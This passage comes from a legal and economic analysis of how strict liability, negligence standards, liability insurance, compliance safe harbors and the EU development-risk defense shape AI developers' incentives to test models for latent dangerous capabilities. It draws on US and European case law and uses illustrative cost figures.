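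Negligence does slightly better here, provided courts use constructive knowledge. The uninformed developer with $100 million still has an expected cost of $5 million. If it searches and installs safeguards, it escapes liability and its expected cost falls to $2 million, so the search is worth $3 million. Escaping liability is the same reward that makes negligence look too generous when the developer can pay in full.

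*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) examines liability for companies that know more than outsiders about their products' risks and cannot pay for all the damage they might cause. It shows that a scale of penalties based only on the evidence a company had gathered when the damage occurred can achieve whatever any liability scheme could, without requiring the company to report its suspicions in advance. But no such scale can make the developer in the example lose more than $100 million, so its expected cost of acting uninformed cannot exceed $5 million. If the developer has to pay for its own safeguards, a penalty that applies only after harm has occurred can therefore never make search worth more than $3 million to it.

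Shavell, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argues that the incentive to reduce risk is weaker when victims may never sue, just as it is when the injurer cannot pay, and that it is generally better to use liability and safety regulation together. Suppose a criminal runs a downloaded copy of the model, and there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone traces the harm to the developer. Under strict liability, the expected cost of acting uninformed falls to $2.5 million. A developer that finds the danger is still slightly better off installing safeguards, which cost $40 million and leave $5 million of expected liability, because releasing without them carries an expected liability of $50 million. Search is therefore worth only $250,000.

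### Liability insurance

Under strict liability, insurance can weaken a risk-averse developer's incentive to search. Bajtelsmit and Thistle examine injurers who can buy insurance for a premium equal to the expected payout. They assume that insurers can see how much care a customer takes, and that the injurer could afford the largest possible damages. They find that strict liability always gives a risk-averse injurer a reason to become informed when it has no insurance, but that with insurance it may prefer not to know.

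The reason is classification risk. In the example, an uninformed developer can buy full cover for $25 million. If it searches, it has a 95% chance of learning that it needs nothing and a 5% chance of learning that it must spend $90 million, made up of $40 million for safeguards and a $50 million premium. Searching is much cheaper on average, but it exposes the developer to the risk of the $90 million bill, which it can avoid by buying insurance without searching.

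In this example, risk aversion would put a developer off searching only if the company preferred paying $25 million for certain to taking a 5% chance of losing $90 million. A large AI company is unlikely to be that cautious. Risk aversion matters more where a search would save only a little, or where a finding could ruin the company.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle also describe an insurance policy that removes the gamble. With the example's numbers, every developer that searches would pay a premium of $4.5 million. If a developer found a danger and installed safeguards, the insurer would reimburse the $40 million spent on them and cover the remaining harm. The policy would not cover harm from a dangerous model without safeguards. A developer that searched would then pay $4.5 million whatever it found, and search would again be worth the full $20.5 million.

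Such a policy works only if the insurer can check what the developer did. If the insurer can't observe searches or safeguards and charges every developer $25 million, search is worth nothing to its customers, because it doesn't lower their premium and they would have to buy any safeguards themselves. Some evidence suggests that insurance often absorbs the cost of liability. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite studies finding that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets, and that outside company directors had to pay personally in only 13 cases in 25 years. They also note that insurers can raise a customer's premium after a claim, so some of the incentive survives.

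Under negligence judged by actual knowledge, insurance makes no difference because informed and uninformed developers both meet the standard of care and so have no liability to insure.

### Courts that judge with hindsight

By the time of a trial, everybody knows that the model was dangerous, and a court may judge the developer by information that nobody had on the day of release. In the example, such a court would find the developer negligent for omitting $40 million of safeguards that would have prevented $450 million of harm. The developer would expect to pay $25 million if it did not search and $2 million if it did. Search would therefore be worth $23 million to the developer, even where the search cost more than it was worth to society.

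Hindsight can also lead developers to take too much care. Suppose the chance of danger is 8.5%. Unless somebody finds a danger, society does slightly better without safeguards, at an expected cost of $42.5 million rather than $44.25 million. But a developer that installs them spends $40 million and can't be found negligent, while one that doesn't expects to pay $42.5 million in damages. So a developer that can't search will install safeguards even though they cost more than they save.

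Faure and colleagues conclude that courts may encourage too little research if they consider only the information available at the time, and too much if they use hindsight. In their view, neither approach is always better, and nobody can say in the abstract which error is worse. For latent AI capabilities, that depends partly on the size of the possible harm. If a search costs $22 million and saves $20.5 million, doing it wastes $1.5 million. If the same search costs $1 million, skipping it loses society $19.5 million.

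Omri Ben-Shahar examined this choice in a 1998 article, *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* According to Faure and colleagues, he argues that a company may still do research when courts rule out hindsight, because it might learn that its product is safer than it believed. If the news is bad, it may try to hide the finding. In Shavell's analysis, by contrast, a company that learns of a danger has to take more care. Under an actual-knowledge rule, a developer confident of hiding bad news would value search at zero instead of minus $2 million, at least if no disclosure duty exposed the finding. But society would gain nothing from a search whose results the developer hid.

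### Can anyone act on a risk they have not imagined?

Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott object that liability for unknown risks cannot make anyone more careful. As Faure and colleagues summarize their argument, people cannot base decisions about care on dangers they don't know exist, and spending more on care in general will not make an unidentified danger less likely. Ben-Shahar's survey credits Guido Calabresi with the related point that threatening an injurer with liability is useless if the injurer believes the harm cannot happen.

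A developer's decision to search depends on how likely it thinks danger is, which may differ from the true probability. A strictly liable developer that believes the chance of danger is 1% values search at $4.1 million, and one that is certain its model is safe values search at nothing, even if the true chance is 5%.

Faure and colleagues reply that liability can still give developers a reason to do research. A developer can't take precautions against an unknown danger, but it can try to find out what the danger is, and it will do so if it expects to pay damages for dangers it misses. They quote the economists Jörg Finsinger and Jürgen Simon, who observed that producers are usually the first to learn about such risks. Schäfer and Ott accept part of this argument, agreeing that society needs ways to make it worthwhile to investigate activities that seem harmless, and that liability can do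 this.

For the reply to hold, the developer must suspect that something might be wrong but need not know what. Ben-Shahar notes that an injurer may know that an activity carries many unforeseen risks without being able to name them, as in his example of handing a loaded gun to a child. Given how late some dangers have surfaced, an AI developer can likewise put some probability on its next model having a danger that isn't yet on its list.

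The objection still applies to capabilities that no existing method could detect. If a search detects only half of all dangerous models, its value under strict liability falls from $20.5 million to $10.25 million, and if it detects none, it has no value under any rule.

### What a safe harbor would take away

The broadest possible safe harbor would block every claim, whether or not the developer searched. Real compliance defenses usually have conditions. Under this one, the developer would expect to pay nothing for harm, so the law would give it no reason to install safeguards. It would then have no legal use for what a search would reveal, and the private value of search would be zero. How much incentive the safe harbor removes depends on the liability rule it replaced.

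| Rule before the safe harbor | Expected cost without search | Expected cost with search | Private value of search | Change under a complete shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | $25m | $4.5m | $20.5m | −$20.5m |
| Negligence by constructive knowledge, where search is worth its cost | $25m | $2m | $23m | −$23m |
| Strict liability, developer has only $100m | $5m | $4.5m | $0.5m | −$0.5m |
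| Negligence by actual knowledge | $0 | $2m | −$2m | +$2m |

A safe harbor therefore removes a large incentive to search where the alternative is strict liability for a developer that can pay damages, or negligence law under which courts expect developers to test properly. It removes little where the developer could not have paid damages anyway. Where courts consider only what the developer actually knew, there is no incentive to remove, and the safe harbor makes searching slightly more attractive because the developer no longer has to fear what it might find. But the developer would have no legal reason to fix a danger it found, so the extra searching might not make anyone safer.

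American negligence law lies somewhere between the two versions in the table, and nobody yet knows how much testing courts will expect of AI developers. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would judge it by what a search would have revealed, and a 50% chance that the court would consider only what it knew. A search is then worth $10.5 million to the developer, halfway between $23 million and minus $2 million. The value is positive as long as the developer puts the chance of the stricter approach above 8%. Even a small positive value can justify a cheap search, such as running existing tests for longer. A search that costs $10 million, perhaps because it delays a release, is justified only if the developer puts that chance at 48% or more.

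## Defenses for following a recognized risk framework

A compliance defense is narrower than a complete shield because the developer has to comply to get it. It also departs from the ordinary American rule on product safety regulations. Under section 4 of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability*, a design or warning that violates a safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation was meant to reduce. Compliance carries less weight, since it "does not preclude as a matter of law a finding of product defect" (quoted in Geistfeld 2014, *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*). A complete compliance defense reverses the rule on compliance, so a company that ran every required test would win.

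Geistfeld traces the ordinary rule to an 1892 case about a railroad crossing. The railroad had taken the precautions that a statute required, but the US Supreme Court held that no legislature or commission could decide in advance what care every crossing would need. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case about a collapsed scaffold, the defendants counted at least 45 states that admit evidence of compliance, which Pennsylvania excludes. At trial, the jury asked whether the federal workplace safety agency inspects every product on the market. The judge told the jurors not to consider the agency at all, and defense lawyers covered the certification stickers on a sample scaffold before the jury examined it.

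Courts usually treat a safety regulation as a minimum, and Geistfeld shows why this can be reasonable even if the regulators did their work well. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm from one danger and $7 million from another. Regulators who considered only one danger would not require the precaution, but a court that considered both would, because together they amount to $13 million of expected harm. The court would not be contradicting the regulators, since they had answered a narrower question.

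Courts sometimes accept compliance as a complete defense. According to the Restatement's commentary, this may be appropriate if the regulation is recent, addresses the very issue in the case, and came out of a thorough and expert process. Geistfeld argues that courts should defer to regulators who considered all the relevant risks, unless something has changed since. The change may be a new precaution, an old precaution that has become cheaper, or a newly discovered risk. A latent dangerous capability that surfaces after release will often be a newly discovered risk, so the judge-made defense would seldom protect an AI developer from liability for it. A legislature that wants to protect developers in such cases has to do so by statute.

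### How prescribed tests become a ceiling

The model from the earlier example illustrates the effect on search. It has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it causes $500 million of harm, or $50 million if the developer spends $40 million on safeguards. Suppose a recognized framework prescribes tests that catch 60% of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are dangerous and the tests catch 30 of them. The other 970 pass, including 20 that are dangerous. After a clean result, the chance that a model is dangerous is 20 in 970, or about 2.1%.

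A further search that settled the matter would still be worth about $8.5 million to society, which is 2.1% of the $410 million saved by finding a danger. A strictly liable developer that could pay its debts would value the search at the same amount, and would pay for it if it cost less.

A developer with a complete compliance defense is protected once it has run the prescribed tests. If that protection holds even when the developer knows of a danger, searching further is worth nothing to it, because it would owe nothing whatever it found. If a finding obliges the developer to add safeguards, the search has a 2.1% chance of costing it $40 million, an expected loss of about $0.8 million. If the developer also had to pay for the harm that safeguards fail to prevent, the expected loss would be about $1.9 million.

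If the defense depends only on running a prescribed set of tests, a developer must run them all to keep it but gains nothing in court by running more.

A weaker defense still limits the developer's incentive to search, but by less. Suppose compliance gives the developer only a presumption, which a plaintiff has a one-in-five chance of overcoming by showing that the framework was inadequate. If the developer is strictly liable when that happens, further search is worth about $1 million to it. That is enough to pay for some longer test runs, but it is only an eighth of what the search is worth to society.

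### What the defense buys

The same defense gives developers a strong reason to run the prescribed tests. A strictly liable developer that can pay in full expects to pay $25 million in damages if it skips them. If it runs them, it expects to pay only $1.2 million, because it has a 3% chance of finding a danger and having to install safeguards, and it owes nothing else. The tests are therefore worth $23.8 million to this developer, although they save society only $12.3 million.

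The table gives the same calculation for the other liability rules. It assumes that a developer must act on what the prescribed tests find, and that the developer then keeps its protection no matter what it learns from further search.

| Liability rule | Prescribed tests, no defense | Prescribed tests, with defense | Further search, no defense | Further search, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
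| Strict liability, developer can pay in full | $12.3m | $23.8m | $8.5m | $0 |
| Negligence by constructive knowledge, where all the testing is worth its cost | $13.8m | $23.8m | $9.5m | $0 |
| Strict liability, developer has only $100m | $0.3m | $3.8m | $0.2m | $0 |
| Negligence by actual knowledge | −$1.2m | −$1.2m | −$0.8m | $0 |

Whether the defense benefits society depends on what developers would have done without it. Suppose the prescribed tests cost $2 million and the further search costs $5 million. Without the defense, a strictly liable developer that can pay damages in full would do both. With it, the developer stops at the prescribed tests, and society loses about $3.5 million for each model that passes them. The developer with only $100 million would do neither without the defense but would run the prescribed tests with it, and society would gain $10.3 million. At these invented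 prices, the gain from one poorly funded developer that starts testing offsets the loss from about three well-funded developers that stop early.

Where courts consider only what a developer actually knew, the defense adds no incentive to search for dangerous capabilities, because a developer that never searches has no liability to escape. A legal requirement to run the tests could work much better in those courts, because breaking it would itself make the developer liable.

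Business groups have argued from incentives for years. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, told the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania that making compliance a defense would encourage manufacturers to comply. Other supporters stress that courts make mistakes. Hylton (2013), in *The Law and Economics of Products Liability*, thinks an ordinary jury is unlikely to judge a product's risks and benefits more accurately than agency experts who have carefully studied the same question. He would like state courts to develop a compliance defense for those cases. The defense would apply only if the experts had weighed the tradeoff that the plaintiff is challenging, so it would not cover a danger that nobody had noticed.

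Court errors can also discourage useful products. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that unpredictable litigation deters firms from entering a market or innovating. If society gains more from an innovation than the innovator does, it may be worth gathering information about firms' risks in advance and using it to set safety standards. This is a reason to value predictability even if developers search somewhat less for dangerous capabilities as a result. Without it, fear of a mistaken jury could lead a developer to abandon a safe model that would have benefited society.

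### Regulation with liability on top

Economists have studied how to combine safety rules with lawsuits since the 1980s. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two by who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers generally know their own models best, which favors liability. But they may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and victims may be unable to trace the harm to them, which favors regulation.

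In Shavell's formal model of combining liability with regulation, a regulator cannot tell dangerous parties from fairly safe ones, so it has to set one standard for all. If it uses regulation alone, the best standard is the level of care that suits the average risk. Parties that pose more risk than average then take too little care, and parties that pose less take too much.

The same difficulty arises with search. Three developers might each have a model that has passed all the prescribed tests but still has a 2.1% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous, the models would cause $100 million, $500 million and $2 billion of harm respectively. If safeguards cost $40 million in each case and prevent nine-tenths of the harm, further search is worth about $1 million, $8.5 million and $36 million. If the search costs $5 million, only the developers of the two more harmful models should do it. A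 regulator that can't tell the three apart either wastes $4 million by requiring everyone to search or forgoes about $35 million by requiring no one to. Strict liability on top of the prescribed tests would solve this, provided the developers can pay, because each would make the right choice about whether to search. A complete compliance defense would remove that liability.

Court error complicates this result. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, study a firm that is unsure how much care a court will expect. Extra care reduces both the harm the firm might have to pay for and its chance of being found negligent. A firm that can predict the court's standard fairly well tends to take too much care, because a little extra greatly reduces that chance, while a firm with very little idea of the standard tends to take too little, because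 extra care barely changes it. They give genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with great legal uncertainty. AI developers now face much the same uncertainty, so a required minimum of testing could correct a shortfall in care. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in a 1998 comment, complete the argument by adding a mild premise. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, find that negligence law used alone has a further weakness where damages cannot fully compensate victims, as with death or serious injury.

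This literature gives much stronger support for prescribing tests than for shielding developers from liability because they ran them. Shavell studies the joint use of regulation and liability, in which a party must meet the standard and still pay for the harm it causes. He finds that the regulator can often set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits leads the riskier parties to exceed it. Kolstad and colleagues similarly conclude that the standard should be below the socially best level of care unless injurers face no liability.

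That exception describes a complete compliance defense. If a legislature gives full protection to developers who follow a framework written as a minimum, it removes the lawsuits that made a low standard acceptable. To avoid a loss, the legislature would have to raise the framework to the level of testing it wants from developers, including those with the most dangerous models.

The defense does the least harm where liability is already weak. In Shavell's model, adding liability to regulation achieves nothing if injurers have few enough assets or face a small enough chance of suit, so removing it does no damage. But where liability is that weak, a government could simply require the tests. The defense is most justified when liability is strong enough for developers to want protection, many of them would still test too little, and legislators will not or cannot require more testing.

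### Who writes the framework

So far the framework has been a fixed set of tests from outside, but a statute might instead protect any developer that follows its own published framework. Tests that catch 60% of dangerous models would cost the developer $1.2 million on average in safeguards, plus the cost of running the tests. Tests that catch 10% would cost $0.2 million in safeguards, and tests that catch nothing would cost nothing in safeguards. All of them would earn the same protection if officials accepted them. A developer that cared only about money would therefore write the weakest framework that officials would accept.

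Under ordinary negligence law, a company with a weak framework risks liability, because a jury can decide that a reasonable developer would have looked harder for dangerous capabilities. The defense removes that risk. It may also reward vagueness, because a plaintiff would find it much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate elicitation" than a promise to give its models 50 million tokens per attempt. A careful company that makes exact commitments could then have a less secure defense than a careless company that makes general ones.

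Reputation and staff pressure keep companies from adopting empty frameworks, and today's frameworks are far from empty. Still, OpenAI chose the categories of danger in its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic was free to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. If the law protects companies for following their own frameworks, they can change the conditions of that protection by revising the frameworks, unless the statute prevents it.

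Frameworks written by outsiders have a different weakness, because outsiders know less than the companies do. Faure and colleagues note that a public authority can study a danger once and share the results with every company, which is cheaper than having each company repeat the work. For dangers that are new to science, however, the authority depends on companies for information because they are closest to the technology. Self-regulation uses their knowledge and is often cheaper for the public, but some scholars regard it as the ultimate form of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the body meant to regulate it.

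Official regulators are open to capture too. A few large companies can organize easily, while the public would struggle to notice that a regulator had neglected to look for unknown risks. Outside auditors may not solve the problem either. In a comment that NTIA quotes, The Future Society warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission external audits to evade liability. If a legislature protects any audited company, an audit with easy standards becomes very valuable to companies.

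### How quickly the framework changes

A framework can also become less effective as models change. Suppose the prescribed tests caught 60% of dangerous models when experts wrote them, but catch only 30% in the next generation. The chance of danger after a clean result rises from 2.1% to about 3.6%, and the social value of further search rises from $8.5 million to $14.6 million, but its value to the shielded developer remains zero. Hacking tests may already have aged in this way, since AISI found that newer models gain much more from large token budgets. A framework that fixed the budget in early 2025 would by now wrongly give many models a clean result.

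Falling costs have a similar effect. If a further search costs $10 million and is worth $8.5 million, the framework should leave it out. If better software later cuts the cost to $1 million, every developer should run the search, but a shielded developer has no legal reason to do so until somebody amends the framework. Under Geistfeld's version of the defense, a judge would address both problems by no longer deferring to an outdated standard. A judge could not do this under a statute that protects compliance with whatever version is in force.

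Frequent updates to the framework would help, but they make the rules less predictable, and predictability is much of the defense's value. Updates also depend on new findings, which usually come from developers first. If shielded developers stop searching beyond the prescribed tests, the people who write the framework lose their best source of evidence that the tests are missing something. Less searching this year can therefore leave next year's required tests inadequate. Independent researchers and government testers can fill part of the gap, though they usually have less access to the models and less computing power.

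### Dangers the framework leaves out

Many safety rules cover only "reasonably foreseeable" risks. As with negligence, the effect on search depends on whether this includes risks that reasonable testing would have revealed. If it doesn't, a company that searches less has fewer risks to test for.

The treatment of dangers outside the framework matters just as much. Section 4 of the Restatement ties the value of compliance to the risks that the regulation addresses, so passing a test for biological weapons would not help a company sued over a computer worm. A statute could likewise protect a developer only against claims about dangers that the framework covers. Suppose the remaining 2.1% chance of danger is split evenly between covered and uncovered risks. Under strict liability with this narrower protection, looking for the uncovered dangers would still be worth about $4.2 million to the developer,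 but it would be worth nothing if the statute blocked every claim against a compliant company.

Even narrow protection may reach further than its drafters intended if it leaves open only negligence claims. The plaintiff would then have to show that the danger was foreseeable, and the developer could use the framework as evidence that it was not. The developer's lawyers would argue that if a panel of experts tried to list the serious dangers and left this one out, no reasonable developer could have been expected to think of it.

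## Defenses for risks that could not have been discovered

A developer that says no expert could have thought of a danger is close to claiming a development-risk defense, which excuses a maker if nobody could have found the defect when it sold the product. This defense may discourage search, because a court has to decide afterwards what somebody could have found, and the answer may depend on how hard the developer and its competitors had looked. It would do no harm if it covered only dangers that nobody could find, since looking for those is a waste of money. Judges have disagreed about the defense since the 1980s, mostly in cases about asbestos, drugs and blood.

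### American courts and the duty to test

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to allow the defense. Workers who had handled asbestos, some since the 1930s, and the families of workers who had died sued the manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers replied that until the 1960s American doctors thought asbestos endangered only workers in textile mills, who breathed much more of the dust. A Texas judge had already concluded that the industry could have known of the wider danger by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey court ruled against the manufacturers even assuming, for the sake of argument, that their account was correct.

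Justice Pashman, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry has spent on safety research. Courts that excuse manufacturers because a danger was unknowable may be rewarding them for having spent too little. A court could try to correct for this by deciding what the industry should have spent in earlier years, then asking experts in the history of technology what that research would have found. Pashman doubted that a jury could follow such an inquiry, let alone settle it. He preferred to make manufacturers pay for undiscovered hazards, which would also give them a reason to do more research.

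The law professor Joseph Page (1983) took a similar view in *Generic Product Risks*. He argued for strict liability for dangers that were unknown at the time of sale and present in every unit of the product, as a latent capability is present in every copy of an AI model. He expected this to provide only a "modest incentive" to improve safety. Some European manufacturers worried instead that strict liability would discourage research, because a company would be liable whatever it did. That reasoning fails for a company that can pay its debts, as the earlier example of a strictly liable developer showed.

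The New Jersey Supreme Court soon retreated from this position in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). The plaintiff blamed her gray teeth on the antibiotic Declomycin, which her father, a doctor, had given her between 1960 and 1963, when she was a small child. The manufacturer said that nobody had known of this side effect. But researchers had been writing about tetracyclines, the family of drugs that includes Declomycin, since 1956, when one reported that tetracycline collected in the growing bones and teeth of mice. In 1959, the year Declomycin went on sale, another reported dark stains on the teeth of 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses of tetracyclines.

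The court held that a manufacturer must warn of dangers it knew about or should have known about from information it could reasonably obtain. That information includes complaints from doctors and customers. The manufacturer must also have an expert's knowledge of its field, and it may have to run its own tests. The court remarked that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing", and it confined *Beshada* to its own facts without overruling it.

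The burden of proof may be the most useful part of *Feldman* for search. The court made the manufacturer prove that it could not have obtained the information, because the manufacturer is the expert and often does the testing. A company that never tested its product will struggle to prove this. The evidence also shows how far constructive knowledge can extend. Feldman's expert thought the manufacturer should have started investigating in 1956, three years before Declomycin went on sale, because of findings in mice given a related drug. An AI developer might likewise have to test for an ability that others had found in a competitor's model.

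California reached a similar position from a more protective starting point. The California Supreme Court's *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) was about DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, about 24 years after US regulators approved it, researchers linked it to a vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. The court ruled that prescription drug makers are not strictly liable for a drug's design but must warn of dangers they know of or that science could reasonably have revealed. The Los Angeles Times' *Firms Win Protection Against Lawsuits Over Defective Drugs* reported that the decision immediately protected about 170 makers of DES. It quoted Justice Mosk's fear that under strict liability, drug companies "might be reluctant to undertake research programs".

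Mosk was thinking of research that produces new drugs. A rule can encourage that research without encouraging research into what is wrong with a drug. In *Brown*, the duty to warn preserves some incentive for safety research, because a company is still liable for failing to warn of dangers it could reasonably have found.

In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991), the Supreme Court of California let an asbestos manufacturer present evidence about what scientists knew at the time, which *Beshada* would have excluded. The court explained in a later opinion that *Anderson* extended the duty to warn from drugs to all products. The rule is a little stricter than negligence because a manufacturer must warn of a danger scientists knew about, even if a reasonable company might have thought a warning unnecessary.

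Massachusetts law once presumed that sellers knew every risk of their products, even risks that nobody could have known. The state's highest court changed this rule in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare* (1998). Sellers would no longer be liable for failing to warn of a risk that was not reasonably foreseeable, or that reasonable testing before sale could not have revealed. They would still be held to an expert's knowledge of the field, and they would have to warn buyers about risks discovered later. The plaintiff, Florence Vassallo, had received silicone breast implants in 1977 and blamed them for a disease of the immune system. She kept her damages because the jury had also found the manufacturer negligent. The company had known that its implants could leak, but had done few animal studies and no clinical ones.

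The judges were following the *Restatement (Third)*. Its commentary makes sellers responsible for reasonable testing before they market a product, and charges them with knowledge of whatever that testing would reveal. Under this constructive knowledge rule, a developer gains nothing by skipping a test that a court would consider reasonable, but it has no legal reason to test further. Pashman's concern applies here too, in a different form, because a court will judge what is reasonable partly by the methods the industry has already developed.

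### Europe's objective test

European lawmakers nearly left the defense out of the Product Liability Directive. In the late 1970s, according to Mildred (2005) in *The development risks defence*, a Council of Europe convention, the first draft of the directive, and reports by the English and Scottish Law Commissions all recommended excluding it. Committees of the European Parliament and others then shifted the debate in favor of the defense. Stolker (1990), in *Objections to the Development Risk Defence*, suspects that fear of American-style litigation played a part. He also notes that the national delegations in one working group could not name a single case from their own experience of damage caused by an undiscoverable risk.

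The resulting 1985 Directive made producers strictly liable for defective products. Under Article 7(e), however, a producer is not liable if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the science and technology that existed when it first supplied the product.

The United Kingdom enacted a softer version, based on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission sued over the difference and lost in 1997 because the European Court of Justice was not convinced that British judges would depart from the Directive. But in its judgment, *Commission v United Kingdom*, the court explained how strict the European test is. *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause*, by Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues, reproduces the main passages.

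The test is objective. A court asks what the most advanced knowledge of the time would have revealed and presumes that the producer had that knowledge, regardless of what the producer actually knew or whether it followed industry practice. Stolker adds that a lack of staff or money is no excuse. A small company therefore has to meet the same standard as a large one, which American negligence law does not always require. Arbour (2014), in *Portrait of Development Risk as a Young Defence*, considers the American and European defenses similar in effect, but notes that the American one is tied to what the producer could foresee and the European one to an objective assessment of knowledge.

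The knowledge must also have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, compared an American study in an international journal with a study by a researcher in Manchuria that appeared only in a local Chinese journal. He thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable because of the second study, which it had no practical way of learning about. English lawyers now call this the "Manchuria exception" and also apply it to unpublished research inside a company's own laboratory.

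Before the judgment, Stolker argued that the obscurity of a journal should not matter. If a Finnish researcher had found a defect, it was discoverable, and a Dutch or German manufacturer could have found it too, unless the Finn had simply been lucky. The court's requirement that knowledge be accessible defeats this argument where the only evidence is an obscure report. The argument still holds where the method was widely known and only the result was obscure, because anybody could have used the method.

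### Two blood cases

English and Dutch courts have disagreed over known dangers that can't be detected in a particular product. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions sued the English blood service. Doctors had known for years that donated blood could carry such an infection, but for part of the period no test could show which bags contained it. Mr Justice Burton rejected the development-risk defense because he held that it covers only unknown dangers. In his view, once a producer knows of a danger, it supplies the product at its own risk, even if it can't tell which units are affected.

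Two years earlier, the District Court of Amsterdam had reached the opposite result in a claim over HIV in donated blood. The supplier had run two regular HIV tests, both with reassuring results. According to Alaimo and colleagues, the court thought the supplier did not have to run further experimental and laborious tests, which needed equipment that was not yet available. The court also said that the small remaining chance of infection was not general knowledge.

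The English ruling gives producers a strong reason to search, because they must keep paying damages for a known danger until they develop a way to detect it. Under the Dutch ruling, they can wait for someone else to build the detection equipment.

Whether an AI developer can use this defense depends largely on how a court describes the danger. People already know that advanced models may help write malicious software. If that is the known danger, Burton's approach would deny the defense to a developer whose model wrote a working computer worm. But the developer would describe the danger more narrowly, as an ability to write this kind of worm with this kind of tool, and argue that nobody had seen it before. Burton's case involved a defect in some bags of an otherwise ordinary product. Every copy of a model has the same capabilities, so his distinction between knowing of a danger and finding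 the affected units doesn't apply neatly to AI.

### The new Directive

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. A business whose computers were infected by a worm would need a different legal basis to recover its own losses.

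Article 11 keeps the development-risk defense but writes the court's objective test into the text. The developer must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". Under the 1985 Directive, a court considers only the state of knowledge on the day the producer put the product into circulation. Article 11 also lets the court consider the period when the product was within the manufacturer's control, which includes any time when the manufacturer can supply software updates.

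This may be the most important change for search. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, a new testing method appears in March, and the model injures somebody in September. Under the old wording, the developer could argue that nobody could have found the danger in January. Under the new wording, a developer that was still running and updating the model in September would have to explain why the March method would not have revealed the danger either, so it has a reason to keep testing after release. It is less clear how this applies to downloadable models, because the developer can publish an updated version but cannot make people install it.

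Member states have always been able to depart from the defense. Finland and Luxembourg used the option under the 1985 Directive to make producers liable for undiscoverable defects in all products. *The Economic and Legal Bases of the Development Risk Defence*, a 2019 article, lists France, Spain and Hungary as using the option in part. France excludes products derived from the human body, such as blood, from the defense, and Spain excludes medicines and food. Germany makes drug companies liable for undiscoverable defects under a separate drug law, which it passed after the thalidomide disaster. None of these partial exceptions was written with software in mind.

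The new Directive lets states keep such rules if they notify the Commission. States can also introduce new ones, but only for specific categories of products, and only if the rules serve the public interest and are proportionate. A government could try to use this power to make AI developers pay for harm from dangers they could not have discovered.

A state would probably find it harder to make the defense conditional on a developer's search for risks. France once allowed the defense only to producers that had acted properly on any defect that emerged within ten years of sale. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against this, because the 1985 Directive let states remove the defense but not change its terms. If the court reads the new Directive the same way, a state could abolish the defense for AI models but could not reserve it for developers that had tested them thoroughly.

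### When only the developer can look

An objective test works best when many people study a product. Independent chemists, university doctors and rival companies can all examine a drug that is on sale. A manufacturer that decides not to investigate its drug can't stop them from publishing what they find. A court will presume that the manufacturer knew of those findings, so ignorance doesn't protect it.

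The test works less well if only the manufacturer can examine the product. If the manufacturer doesn't look for a danger, nobody does, and its lawyers can later say truthfully that no published research pointed to it. The company's failure to look therefore helps determine what counts as discoverable. Alaimo and colleagues reach this conclusion about industries in which one company, or a few that cooperate, produce most of the relevant knowledge. Such companies have an incentive not to advance the state of the art and to keep quiet about defects they find. Where companies compete, or where outsiders produce the knowledge, Alaimo and colleagues think the defense does good because it gives companies a clear standard to keep up with.

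In the earlier example, without the defense, a strictly liable developer that can pay in full has an expected cost of $25 million if it doesn't search and $4.5 million if it does. The defense reduces the expected cost of not searching to $25 million multiplied by the chance that a court would rule the danger discoverable. The expected cost of searching stays at $4.5 million, assuming that a developer that has found a danger can no longer claim that nobody could have found it.

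If outsiders have studied similar models so closely that this chance is 80%, not searching costs the developer $20 million, and searching leaves it $15.5 million better off. If only the developer could have looked and the chance is 10%, not searching costs $2.5 million, and searching leaves it $2 million worse off. The developer breaks even on searching when the chance is 18%.

Alaimo and colleagues go further, suggesting that a producer might keep the defense even after privately finding a danger, because unpublished knowledge isn't accessible. That seems doubtful, because a producer that has found a defect will struggle to prove it was impossible to find. The victim could usually sue for negligence as well.

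Stolker thought an unscrupulous producer might do as little research as possible and sell as quickly as it can, because the 1985 Directive judges a producer as of the day the product went into circulation. He expected a court to hold such a producer liable if more research would have revealed the defect, but he did not know how much more the court should require, such as one year or five. In AI, even a few months of testing can be costly, and a competitor may release two models in a year.

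Frontier AI has several features that Alaimo and colleagues consider dangerous when combined with the defense. The technology is young and changes quickly, a few companies lead it, and much of what they know about their models is private. Even when outside evaluators get access, some of their evidence stays secret, as it did when METR reviewed Anthropic, so competitors could later say they had not been able to see it.

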